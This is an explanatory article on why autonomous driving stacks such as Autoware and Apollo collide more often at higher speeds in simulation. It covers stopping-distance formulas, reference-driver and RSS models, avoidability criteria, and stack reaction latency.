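# Collision rates of autonomous driving stacks at rising speed in simulated traffic

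## What is being tested, and what does it mean to fail with speed?

An autonomous vehicle depends on software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call this software a driving stack because it usually consists of several programs that pass their results from one to the next. Developers and outside researchers test stacks in simulated traffic, where a crash hurts no one and they can repeat the same dangerous moment at any speed. A stack that brakes in time for a car turning across its path at 20 km/h may hit the same car at 40 km/h. Whether that crash counts against the software depends on what a careful driver could have done in the same situation, so the number of crashes alone is not enough to judge a stack.

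The ego vehicle is the one the stack drives. A scripted vehicle is another road user whose motion the test fixes in advance; papers often call it an NPC, from the video-game term "non-player character". Much of the academic work uses one of two open-source stacks, Autoware or Apollo. The computer scientist Shinpei Kato started Autoware as an academic project, and the non-profit Autoware Foundation has overseen it since 2018. The Chinese company Baidu first released Apollo in 2017. In *CARLA-Autoware-Bridge*, Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues (2024) judged these to be the most advanced open-source stacks built from separate modules.

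### One hazard on its way through the stack

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h on a road with two lanes in its direction. Fifteen metres ahead, a car doing 22 km/h in the other lane starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane. Testers call this manoeuvre a cut-in and the gap at which it begins the trigger distance.

Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and often radar respond first. Perception software then detects the car in the sensor data as an object of a certain size at a certain place, and tracks it over time to work out its speed and heading. Meanwhile, localization software finds the ego vehicle's position on a stored map, which the stack needs to identify the lane the vehicle is in.

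Prediction estimates where the other car will go over the next few seconds. The outcome of a cut-in often depends on this step, because the planner is unlikely to brake for a car that is predicted to stay in its lane. Apollo has a separate prediction module, while Autoware makes prediction the last part of perception in the layout that the Autoware Foundation describes in *Architecture 1.0*. Planning uses the predicted paths to produce a trajectory, which is a path for the ego vehicle with a speed at each point. In a cut-in, the trajectory should slow the ego vehicle until it can follow the other car at a safe distance. Control turns the trajectory into pedal and steering commands, and corrects them as the vehicle's actual motion departs from the plan.

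A fault at any of these steps can end in the same crash. The stack may detect the car late, or track it well and predict the wrong path, or do both correctly and still brake too gently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a cut-in with the last of these faults. Autoware began to brake within a second, but its deceleration peaked at about 3 m/s², and it needed more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid contact.

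Stacks with this division of labour are modular. An end-to-end stack replaces most or all of the chain with neural networks that learn from driving data to turn sensor readings into a trajectory or a set of commands. In the cut-in, such a stack may brake without producing a labelled "car" or a predicted path that an engineer could inspect. The Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes drawbacks of both designs. Hand-coded modules cope poorly with negotiated manoeuvres such as merging, and with situations their programmers did not foresee. A single large network is hard to debug and validate, and if it simply imitates human drivers, it may also learn to ignore stop signs as some of them do.

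In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues ran Autoware and six end-to-end driving programs through the same scenarios. After a crash, they could check Autoware's records and see that it had predicted an unrealistic path for the other car. They could also drive Autoware at up to 40 km/h, but one of the end-to-end programs could reach only about 18 km/h and two others only 14.4 km/h. They therefore ran all six end-to-end programs at 14 km/h. They warn that the low limits may hide problems that would appear at higher speeds.

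The two designs are no longer clearly distinct. Autoware's default stack already uses neural networks to detect objects in lidar data, and Autoware 2.0, which the Autoware Foundation's *News* dates to 2 November 2026, lets users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one.

### Closing the loop

In a closed-loop simulation, the stack's commands move the ego vehicle and so change what the stack senses next. *DriveTester* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2024) describes a loop of this kind around Apollo. At each time step, a traffic simulator computes the position, speed and acceleration of every road user, and a bridge program translates these into messages that Apollo can read. Apollo sends back control commands, which the simulator applies to a model of the vehicle's motion to compute the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed for the next step. Replaying a recorded drive provides no such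 feedback, so even if the stack commands full braking, the recorded view continues towards the obstacle.

The drawback of closed-loop testing is that the stack's own driving alters the test. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which Apollo faced a cut-in taken from a traffic dataset. The gap at the start of the manoeuvre was 7 m in the dataset but about 36 m in the simulation, because Apollo had slowed down in response to the other vehicle. A tester who looked only at the outcome might wrongly conclude that Apollo had handled a 7 m cut-in.

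Loops also differ in how much of the stack they test. *DriveTester* gives Apollo the true positions of other vehicles, with no images or laser returns to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that most existing testing techniques leave perception out. Such tests can catch a bad plan but not a late detection, and the vehicle travels farther during that delay at higher speeds.

Simulators that generate artificial sensor data include CARLA and AWSIM. CARLA is a general open-source driving simulator with a range of maps and vehicles, and it needs a bridge program to work with Autoware. AWSIM was built for Autoware, so it connects directly. AWSIM-Labs is a version of AWSIM from the Autoware Foundation.

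### Measuring a failure

Collision rate means the share of runs that end in a collision, unless the source names another denominator, such as distance driven. It treats a near miss and a comfortable stop alike. Time to collision fills part of that gap. It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocity, and for one vehicle behind another it is a simple quotient:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

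In the cut-in above, the ego vehicle gains on the other car at 18 km/h, or 5 m/s, so once that car is in the lane, a 15 m gap would close in 3 seconds. If the ego vehicle were travelling at 58 km/h, the closing speed would be 10 m/s and the time 1.5 seconds. Tran and colleagues compute this time to collision at every frame of a simulation and keep the lowest value from each collision-free run. In one group of nine runs, Autoware hit nothing, but its lowest values were between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds. The collision rate for those runs is zero, which doesn't show how close they came to a collision.

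Time to collision assumes constant velocity, so it has no value while the other car is still driving parallel in its own lane, even if a human driver could clearly see that the car is about to move over. At constant velocity, the two vehicles would never touch.

A test gives the stack a target speed, called the set speed, but the vehicle may be travelling at a different speed when the hazard begins. Kaljavesi and colleagues told Autoware to hold 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) along a straight road in CARLA. With the default settings of the program that converted Autoware's commands into pedal positions, the vehicle never reached that speed. It did so only after they tuned the settings, and even then its speed varied in places. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, treat the stack as a black box whose speed the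 tester cannot control. They define each cut-in by the gap and the relative speed between the two vehicles, which leaves the ego vehicle's absolute speed to the stack.

A speed sweep repeats a scenario at several ego speeds, usually to find a failure threshold. This is the ego speed at which the collision rate crosses a stated level, such as one half. If a stack collides in 1 run out of 10 at 30 km/h and in 7 out of 10 at 40 km/h, its one-half threshold for that scenario probably lies between those speeds. The threshold depends on the scenario as well as the stack. In a cut-in scenario, for example, starting the cut-in from further away will normally raise the threshold, even with the same software.

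### Three claims about speed

"The stack fails more at higher speed" can mean that collisions become more frequent, that they become more severe, or that avoidable collisions become more frequent, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The first claim is almost certain when the trigger distance is fixed. A faster vehicle travels farther both before its brakes act and while they slow it, so above some speed it will hit the obstacle regardless of who or what is driving. The second claim holds because a car at 40 km/h has four times the kinetic energy it had at 20 km/h, so an impact does more harm even if impacts are no more common. For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat crash rate and crash severity as separate statistics. Only the third claim counts against the software, because the first two would also hold for a car with an excellent human driver.

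The test needs a standard for which collisions were avoidable. Tran and colleagues use a model of a careful driver published by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, an industry body. This reference driver is a formula for how long an attentive and skilled human would take to notice a hazard, judge it and brake, and how hard that person would brake. Tran and colleagues run the scenario with the formula controlling the ego vehicle. If it avoids a collision, any collision by a stack in the same scenario counts as avoidable. In one of their cases, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h and an oncoming car makes a U-turn in front of it at 10 km/h. The reference driver collides if the turn begins 15 m away but avoids the collision if it begins 16 m away.

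An invented example shows how far the raw collision rate can mislead. Suppose a stack faces 100 scenarios at 20 km/h, all avoidable, and crashes in 10. At 50 km/h, with the same trigger distances, only 60 are still avoidable. The stack crashes in 6 of those and in all the other 40. Its overall collision rate rises from 10% to 46%, but its rate in avoidable scenarios is 10% at both speeds, so the sweep gives no evidence that the software performs worse at the higher speed.

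Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by increasing the trigger distance with speed. For the U-turn at 10 km/h, with the ego vehicle one lane further out than the lane nearest the oncoming traffic, they began the manoeuvre 17 m away when the ego vehicle was travelling at 20 km/h and 35 m away at 40 km/h. This kept the collision in each test just avoidable. In every scenario, at least one system had a collision-free run, which is decent evidence that they put the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions in a reasonable place.

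Liu and colleagues instead exclude a cut-in as infeasible if it would require harder braking than any human driver used in recorded cut-ins. Calò and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if a different setting of the stack's planner would have prevented it. Tran and colleagues object that this makes the result depend on one planner's design and misses crashes that start in perception or control, where no planner setting would help.

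The reference driver also has weaknesses. It only brakes, so swerving might avoid some collisions that it cannot, and assuming slower or faster human reactions would change which collisions count as unavoidable. It also takes the ego vehicle's speed as given. A stack that drives too fast for the conditions can therefore have its crash classed as unavoidable, even though a careful person might have approached more slowly. This is tolerable in a speed sweep, where the tester chooses the speed, but it would be a poor way to judge a stack that chooses its own.

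### What "production-grade" covers

Tran and colleagues describe Autoware as "production-grade", and Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026) count it among production stacks because it runs on real vehicles. The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Documentation* uses the phrase "production-ready". These terms mean that companies have built working vehicles on the code, not that it has passed a particular test or been certified.

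Some of those vehicles carry the public. TIER IV (2024), the company Kato founded, announced a Level 4 certification for an autonomous bus service in Shiojiri, Japan, at up to 35 km/h on roads shared with pedestrians and ordinary traffic. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under limited conditions without needing a human to take over. TIER IV also supplies a bus that runs Autoware between Komatsu's railway station and airport. As evidence of deployment, Tran and colleagues cite the Autoware Foundation's *Case Studies*, which covers a campus shuttle in Tallinn and transport at Yamaha's factories, but also demonstrations, trials and a student racing programme.

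Tran and colleagues tested a stock Autoware release, version 0.41.2 from February 2025, rather than any of these. They ran it in AWSIM-Labs on a simulated car with one camera and three lidars. The Shiojiri bus runs AI Pilot, a package that combines Autoware with TIER IV's choice of sensors and computer, on a fixed route. The tests also went up to 40 km/h, faster than the bus is allowed to drive itself. A collision in the simulator is therefore a finding about the open-source release in that set-up. A deployed variant may have the same flaw, since the two share code, but the simulator's collision rate doesn't measure the bus's crash risk.

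The results apply even less to Waymo, Zoox or Tesla, which rely on proprietary software and on testing at a scale that academic groups cannot match (Meka, Gutha and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, but they chose it because researchers can access it.

Even the software called "Autoware" changes over time. Liu and colleagues told its developers that it was stopping unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the fault. Autoware failed the cut-in test in the 2025 version of their assessment but passed it in the October 2026 version, with no collisions in 108 runs, though the set of test cases had also changed. The published tests all predate Autoware 2.0.

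## Why does a collision get harder to avoid as speed rises?

As speed rises, the distance a vehicle covers while braking grows much faster than the distance it covers before the brakes act.

The reaction delay runs from the moment the sensors could first pick up the hazard to the moment the brakes begin to act. The vehicle keeps its speed v during that time, so a delay of t seconds costs it v·t metres. If the brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, it comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) metres. The sum is the stopping distance:

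stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the reaction delay and quadruples the braking distance. The two distances are equal when v = 2·a·t, where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and t is the delay. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², this speed is 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. At 20 km/h, the same vehicle covers 5.6 m during the delay and only 2.2 m while braking. At 100 km/h, it covers 28 m during the delay and 55 m while braking. A quicker reaction therefore matters more than stronger brakes at town speeds, but less on a motorway.

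Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, give figures for the first term. They cite reports that commercial autonomous vehicles travelling at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) could avoid an obstacle 5 m away with an average computing delay of 164 milliseconds, but needed 8.3 m with an unusually long delay of 740 milliseconds. The extra 3.3 m is about the distance a vehicle covers at that speed in the extra time. They also measured how much delay a vehicle could tolerate when a car 10 m ahead braked suddenly, by increasing the delay in the control command until the vehicle crashed. The limit was 622 milliseconds at 20 km/h and a third less, 411 milliseconds, at 35 km/h, because braking from the higher speed used up more of the gap.

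### The reference driver's stopping distance

The formula above assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once. The reference driver, the Japanese carmakers' model of a careful human, is more realistic. After perceiving a hazard, it takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to act. Its deceleration then rises steadily to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

Tran and colleagues explain that the 0.4 seconds come from experiments with people. The 0.75 seconds cover lifting the foot from the accelerator, moving it to the brake and engaging the brake. Japanese police and courts use the same figure. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes both values in UN Regulation 157, which sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems.

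The gradual build-up adds a little distance. If τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength, the vehicle loses a·τ/2 of its speed in that time, half of what full braking would have taken off. Adding up the distances before, during and after the build-up gives:

stopping distance = v·(t + τ/2) + v²/(2a) − a·τ²/24

The last term is only 11 cm for the reference driver, so the build-up has nearly the same effect as another 0.3 seconds of delay. With v in metres per second, the formula becomes 1.45·v + v²/15.2 − 0.11, which gives these distances:

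| Speed | Before the brakes act | While braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 4 m | 10 m |
| 40 km/h | 13 m | 11 m | 24 m |
| 60 km/h | 19 m | 23 m | 42 m |
| 80 km/h | 26 m | 39 m | 65 m |
| 120 km/h | 38 m | 83 m | 121 m |

Stopping distance grows by a factor of 2.4 when speed doubles from 20 to 40 km/h, and by a factor of 2.9 when it doubles from 60 to 120 km/h. The factor would approach four at still higher speeds, because the distance travelled during the delay before braking would be a smaller share of the total.

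The table leaves out the time the driver needs to perceive the hazard, which depends on the scenario. In a cut-in, the model counts the hazard as perceived once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways. A car drifting across at 1 m/s takes 0.375 seconds to move that far, while the ego vehicle travels another 4 m at 40 km/h.

Software may react faster than this driver. With the same brakes but only half a second of delay, a vehicle could stop from 40 km/h in 17 m instead of 24 m. Under the UNECE regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that the regulation's human model could not.

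### Just past the threshold

If a stationary obstacle comes into view 24.1 m ahead, the reference driver can only just stop in time from 40 km/h. The next table gives the speed at which the same driver would hit the obstacle after approaching slightly faster.

| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 |
| 41 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 45 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 58 km/h |

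One extra kilometre per hour turns a complete stop into an impact at 13 km/h. The reason is that a braking vehicle sheds most of its speed in the last few metres. If the obstacle stands in those metres, the vehicle still has the speed it would have lost there:

impact speed = √(2a × missing distance)

The missing distance is the stopping distance minus the distance available. At 41 km/h it is only 0.8 m, but full braking would take off the last 13 km/h over that distance. The formula holds as long as the brakes reach full strength before the impact.

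The delay before full braking makes the collision worse. At 50 km/h, the car travels 16 m before the brakes act and almost 8 m more while they build up. Full braking begins less than 30 cm before the obstacle, and the car hits it with two thirds of its original kinetic energy. Without this delay, a car that needed the whole distance to stop from 40 km/h would hit the obstacle at only 30 km/h after approaching at 50 km/h.

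A tester who raised the speed in steps of 10 km/h would see a safe stop at 40 km/h and a serious crash at 50 km/h, with no light collisions first as a warning. With a real stack, the change is usually less abrupt because the delay varies from run to run. If the delay in this example grew by half a second, the highest speed from which the driver could stop would fall from 40 to 34 km/h. Between those speeds, the same test could end in a stop or a collision.

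Impact speed matters even when no driver could have stopped in time. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts events by whether they are reasonably foreseeable and whether they are preventable. Under this framework, a system is not safe enough if it has a crash that was both foreseeable and preventable. If the event was foreseeable but not preventable, the system should reduce the harm, which in practice means braking as early and as hard as it can.

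### When the other vehicle is moving

If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the ego vehicle only has to slow to that speed. The same formula gives the gap it needs, with the closing speed in place of v. In the cut-in described earlier, with a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 18 km/h, the reference driver needs 8.8 m after perceiving the hazard. At twice that closing speed, the driver would need 21 m, which is more than the gap.

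The UNECE regulation uses this calculation for cut-ins, but expresses it as a time. A lane-keeping system must avoid a car that cuts in at a lower, steady speed if the time to collision is more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment the car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane line. The duty applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula is the stopping distance divided by the closing speed, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. It gives 0.77 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 1.18 seconds at 10 m/s. The same time to collision can therefore be enough at a low closing speed and too short at a high one.

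A harder case is a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of formulas for how much room a careful road user should leave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They start from the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as the model expects any car to brake. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, may even speed up during that time, and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The safe following distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's braking distance:

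d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and b_max is the strongest braking the front car may use. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

For illustration, suppose the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Two cars both travelling at 40 km/h need 16 m between them, and at 80 km/h they need 48 m. The closing speed is zero in both cases, so the time to collision doesn't show that the second pair needs three times the distance. The required gap grows this fast because, in the formula, the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If both braked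 equally hard and the rear car didn't speed up, the squared terms would cancel, leaving only v·ρ, which is 5.6 m at 40 km/h and 11 m at 80 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. It may carry on for the response time, within the acceleration limit, and must then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. They prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

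The choice of b_max is therefore a compromise. A high value covers more emergencies but forces cars to keep long gaps. With an infinite value, the last term disappears and the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they point out would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these values.

The formula can also miss a collision when the rear car brakes harder than the front one. It compares where the two cars stop, which is the closest they get only if the rear car brakes less hard. Otherwise, the rear car can hit the front one while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is safely behind.

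For two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, the RSS distance is the sum of both stopping distances, each including a response time. Two reference drivers meeting at 40 km/h would need 48 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides separate formal safety theorems for the following and oncoming cases, assuming that a car must stop and change gear before it can reverse direction. The RSS sum assumes that both cars brake, but in a simulated test a scripted oncoming car often doesn't. The reference driver takes 24 m and 2.9 seconds to stop from 40 km/h, and a car approaching at a steady 10 km/h covers 8 m in that time. The gap would therefore have to be at least 32 m for the ego vehicle to stop before they met.

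### The highest safe speed for a given sensing range

A vehicle can brake only for what it has detected. If it reliably detects obstacles at a distance D, its stopping distance must not exceed D. Solving the basic formula for speed gives the limit:

highest safe speed = √((a·t)² + 2·a·D) − a·t

The reaction delay t should include the brake build-up, so for the reference driver it is about 1.45 seconds. In the regulation, the driver's full braking applies to a road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, which means a dry surface with good grip. The last column below is for a wet road, assuming that water halves the available braking to 3.8 m/s².

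| Reliable detection range | Highest safe speed, dry | Highest safe speed, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 41 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 50 m | 67 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 100 m | 106 km/h | 81 km/h |

Doubling the detection range from 50 to 100 m raises the highest speed at which a car can stop within that range on a dry road by less than 60%. A wet road increases stopping distance by a larger percentage at higher speeds, because it lengthens only the braking part, which makes up more of the total as speed rises. At 40 km/h, stopping distance grows by a third, from 24 to 32 m. At 120 km/h, it grows by 60%, from 121 to 194 m. A stack that passes a test at 40 km/h on a dry simulated road may therefore fail the same test on a wet one with the same software.

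The UNECE regulation applies the same reasoning. A manufacturer must declare how far ahead its lane-keeping system can detect other road users, and that distance limits the top speed the manufacturer may declare. A top speed of 60 km/h requires 46 m, 100 km/h requires 90 m, and 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, requires 150 m. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s² and, from 70 km/h upwards, allow for a delay of roughly half a second before braking begins. Because a vehicle cannot brake that hard on a slippery road, the system must also lower its maximum speed to suit the braking and detection range it actually has.

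In Autoware's emergency braking module, a distance setting that works at low speed can be too short at a higher one. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, the module triggers an emergency stop when an obstacle on the vehicle's predicted path is closer than an RSS distance. With the default response time of 1 second, braking at 3 m/s² and a margin of 2 m, that distance for a stationary obstacle is 13 m at 20 km/h and 34 m at 40 km/h.

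By default, the predicted path extends only 1.5 seconds ahead. At a steady 20 km/h, the path is about 8 m long, and braking to a stop at 3 m/s² takes about 5 m. At 40 km/h, the path is about 17 m long, but braking takes about 21 m. The path length grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. With these values, the braking distance exceeds the path length above about 32 km/h, even if braking starts without delay.

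Autoware may still avoid a crash above 32 km/h, because the module is a fallback for cases that the rest of the stack has missed, and the vehicle's actual emergency braking may be harder than the 3 m/s² in the calculation. Users can also lengthen the path, though the Autoware Foundation warns that looking further ahead may cause more unnecessary emergency stops.

### Testing the limit in simulation

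Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, compared a calculated speed limit with simulated crashes. They added a safety shield to Apollo 5.0, a 2019 version of the stack. A safety shield is a separate monitor that overrides a stack's commands when a collision threatens. Theirs searches the lidar data for obstacles with a simple geometric method whose limits, unlike those of Apollo's neural networks, they could work out mathematically. If the shield finds an obstacle in the vehicle's path that Apollo has missed, it brakes.

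The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the geometric method to be guaranteed to detect it. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and the rear of a saloon car assumed to be 0.75 m high, the calculated safe speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That limit corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of about 21 m. The simulated lidar could reach 100 m, and using that advertised range in the formula would give a limit of roughly 140 km/h.

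The shield can keep a fairly high speed safe with a short range because it reacts almost at once. The calculation includes only 0.01 seconds for computing. With the same 21 m range and the same braking, a driver with the reference reaction delay could safely drive at only 36 km/h. The 0.01 seconds is a little optimistic, since the slowest measured detection and decision steps add up to 0.048 seconds, but the longer time would lower the shield's limit only to 17.4 m/s (about 63 km/h).

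Bansal and colleagues put a stationary vehicle in the ego vehicle's path. They varied the initial speed from 5 to 40 m/s in steps of 5, and the initial distance from 10 to 100 m in steps of 10. They ran each of the 80 combinations ten times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first set-up, Apollo drove without the shield. In the second, the ego vehicle braked fully from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve. In the third, they removed the obstacle from Apollo's detections, so only the shield could prevent a crash.

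They plotted the worst outcome for each combination against the bound

v = √(2 × 7.5 × d)

where d is the initial distance in metres. This is the highest speed from which a vehicle could stop with constant braking at 7.5 m/s² and no delay. It is 12 m/s for a distance of 10 m, 27 m/s for 50 m and 39 m/s for 100 m. At 40 m/s, therefore, no distance in the test was long enough for a stop.

Below the calculated limit of 17.71 m/s, the shield's worst outcomes matched those of immediate full braking. This strongly supports the calculation, but it doesn't mean that every run below the limit ended safely. A vehicle that starts 10 m away at 15 m/s cannot brake in time, because the bound for that distance is 12 m/s. The other 29 combinations of speed and starting distance at 5, 10 and 15 m/s are within the bound.

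Above the limit, the shield had more collisions than immediate full braking did. In these runs, the vehicle could have stopped if it had braked at the start, but the shield was not guaranteed to detect the obstacle early enough. Some runs still ended in a safe stop. Bansal and colleagues explain that the lidar sometimes detected the obstacle beyond the guaranteed range, false alarms sometimes caused the vehicle to brake early, and Apollo sometimes slowed down on its own when the obstacle was far away.

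The two limits account for different collisions. Beyond the bound, physics rules out a stop, while above the lower limit of 17.71 m/s, this sensor and detection method can no longer guarantee one. The test doesn't locate the lower limit precisely, because the nearest speeds tested were 15 and 20 m/s. It also covers only a stationary obstacle and a shield that reacts within hundredths of a second, while a complete stack has to pass its data through many more steps before it brakes.

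## How long does a driving stack take to react?

Published reaction times range from less than a tenth of a second to several seconds, partly because studies start and stop timing at different points. Most measure only the middle of the delay, from when the sensor data arrives to when the plan is finished.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Some of the delay occurs before any software runs. A lidar that scans ten times a second will take another 100 milliseconds to pick up a pedestrian who steps out just after it has scanned that spot. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the wait is at most 33 milliseconds.

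Perception then has to find the object in the new frame, which is one image or one lidar scan. A single detection may be a false alarm, so many stacks wait for several detections before they respond. According to Liu and colleagues in *COLA*, a stack typically starts tracking a new object only after detecting it in a set number of recent frames. Until then, prediction and planning ignore it. Once they have processed it, the stack sends a control command to the brakes, which need a moment to build up pressure.

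Programs also wait for one another. If a frame arrives while a program is still working on the previous one, the new frame has to wait. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the time from a hazard to the stack's decision as a sum:

reaction time = wait for the sensor + computing time + waiting time between programs

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings for most of this chain on a full-size vehicle running a March 2024 release of Autoware. The mean time from sensor data to plan was 522 ms. The table below breaks that figure down and adds the parts the paper didn't measure. The sensor wait is the longest possible for the vehicle's lidar, which scanned ten times a second. The confirmation and brake times are assumptions for illustration.

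| Part of the delay | Time | At 30 km/h | At 60 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next lidar scan | up to 100 ms | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 3.3 m |
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 ms | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Localization | 31 ms | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Perception, including prediction | 281 ms | 2.3 m | 4.7 m | 9.4 m |
| Two more scans to confirm the object (assumed) | 200 ms | 1.7 m | 3.3 m | 6.7 m |
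| Planning | 119 ms | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Brakes begin to act (assumed) | 200 ms | 1.7 m | 3.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Total | 1.02 s | 8.5 m | 17 m | 34 m |

A total of about one second is only slightly quicker than the reference driver, who needs 1.15 seconds after perceiving a hazard.

Autoware's programs exchange messages through software called ROS 2, which converts and copies the data at each step. This took 369 of the 522 ms measured. He and Shi wrote a replacement that lets programs on the same computer read sensor data from shared memory. They estimate that using it throughout would cut the mean to 290 ms and save 4.1 m of travel at 64 km/h. On the vehicle, they installed it only for localization, so the 290 ms is partly a projection.

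### How many frames per second are enough?

The frame rate affects both how long a stack waits for sensor data and how long it takes to confirm an object. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that calculates the lowest rate at which a stack can process camera images and still avoid a collision.

In the model, the ego vehicle must be able to react and brake within 90% of the available distance, and must end up no faster than 90% of the other vehicle's speed. The model assumes it brakes at 4.9 m/s², or at 10% more than its current braking if that is higher. The model starts with a processing time of one second per frame and shortens it in steps of 33 ms until both conditions hold. The required frame rate is one divided by that time. If a camera has several road users in view, the most urgent one sets the rate.

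The reaction time in this calculation includes a delay for confirming the object:

reaction time = l + K × (l − l₀)

Here l is the processing time per frame being considered, l₀ is the system's current processing time per frame, and K is the number of frames it takes to confirm an object, which Hsiao and colleagues set to 5. For a system now running at 30 frames per second, l₀ is 33 ms. Slowing it to 10 frames per second would give a reaction time of 433 ms, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 7.2 m. Halving that rate to 5 frames per second would more than double the reaction time, to 1.03 seconds, and the car would travel 17 m.

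Because the formula subtracts l₀, it counts only the extra confirmation time caused by slowing down. It leaves out the 167 ms that five frames take at 30 frames per second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.8 m. The model also has no separate terms for planning or the brakes. The 90% limits and fairly gentle braking leave some margin for these omissions.

To check the model, Hsiao and colleagues ran an NVIDIA driving stack in simulation at rates from 1 to 30 frames per second, ten times at each rate. They compared the lowest rate that avoided a collision with the highest required rate the model calculated during each drive.

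| Scenario | Ego speed | Lowest rate without a collision | Rate from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle | 32 km/h | 2 per second | 4–7 |
| The same | 64 km/h | 6 per second | 6.5–11.7 |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 64 km/h | 3 per second | 4.6–7.1 |
| Close cut-in | 97 km/h | 3 per second | 4.4–6.9 |
| Ordinary cut-in | 113 km/h | under 1 per second | 3.9–7.3 |
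| Car 50 m ahead brakes to a stop | 113 km/h | under 1 per second | 2–8 |

Only the first two rows compare the same scenario at different speeds, and there doubling the speed tripled the required rate. Across different scenarios, speed is a poor predictor of the required rate, since two of the least demanding cases were also the fastest. In those cases the other car was probably in view from the start, so the stack could confirm it before it became dangerous. The stationary obstacle was hidden until the car ahead moved away, so the stack had to confirm it while already approaching it.

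The model's rate was always higher than the stack needed, sometimes several times higher, so it is a cautious estimate, at least in these scenarios.

Hsiao and colleagues also used the model to calculate the required frame rate over a range of speeds at distances of 30 m and 100 m. Up to 40 km/h, two frames per second were enough at both distances. Above that speed, the required rate at 100 m never exceeded five. At 30 m, it depended on how fast the other vehicle was still going, but few combinations of speeds required 15 or more, because in most of the harder ones no frame rate could prevent a crash.

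### Why the slowest responses matter

Whether a car collides depends on the stack's delay at that particular moment, and an average can hide occasional long delays. Suppose one stack always takes 150 ms to react, while another takes 100 ms in 95% of cases and 1.1 seconds in the other 5%. Both average 150 ms. At 40 km/h, a car running the first stack travels 1.7 m before it reacts. A car running the second usually travels 1.1 m, but one time in twenty it travels 12 m.

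A slow response is more likely to cause a crash at higher speed. In Liu and colleagues' test, when the car ahead braked suddenly, the vehicle had to respond within 622 ms at 20 km/h and 411 ms at 35 km/h to avoid a crash. A 500 ms response would therefore have been fast enough at 20 km/h but too slow at 35 km/h. Delays that long do occur, since the commercial vehicles they cite averaged 164 ms but sometimes took 740 ms.

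Slow responses are also more likely in heavy traffic, when the stack has more objects to process. In Apollo, heavy traffic made prediction take up to 1.5 times as long and planning up to 1.8 times as long.

He and Shi calculated a 99th percentile of 1,037 ms for Autoware, about twice the mean, by adding the 99th percentiles of the four modules. The true value for the whole chain is probably lower, because the modules would rarely all be slow at once, although heavy traffic could slow several of them together.

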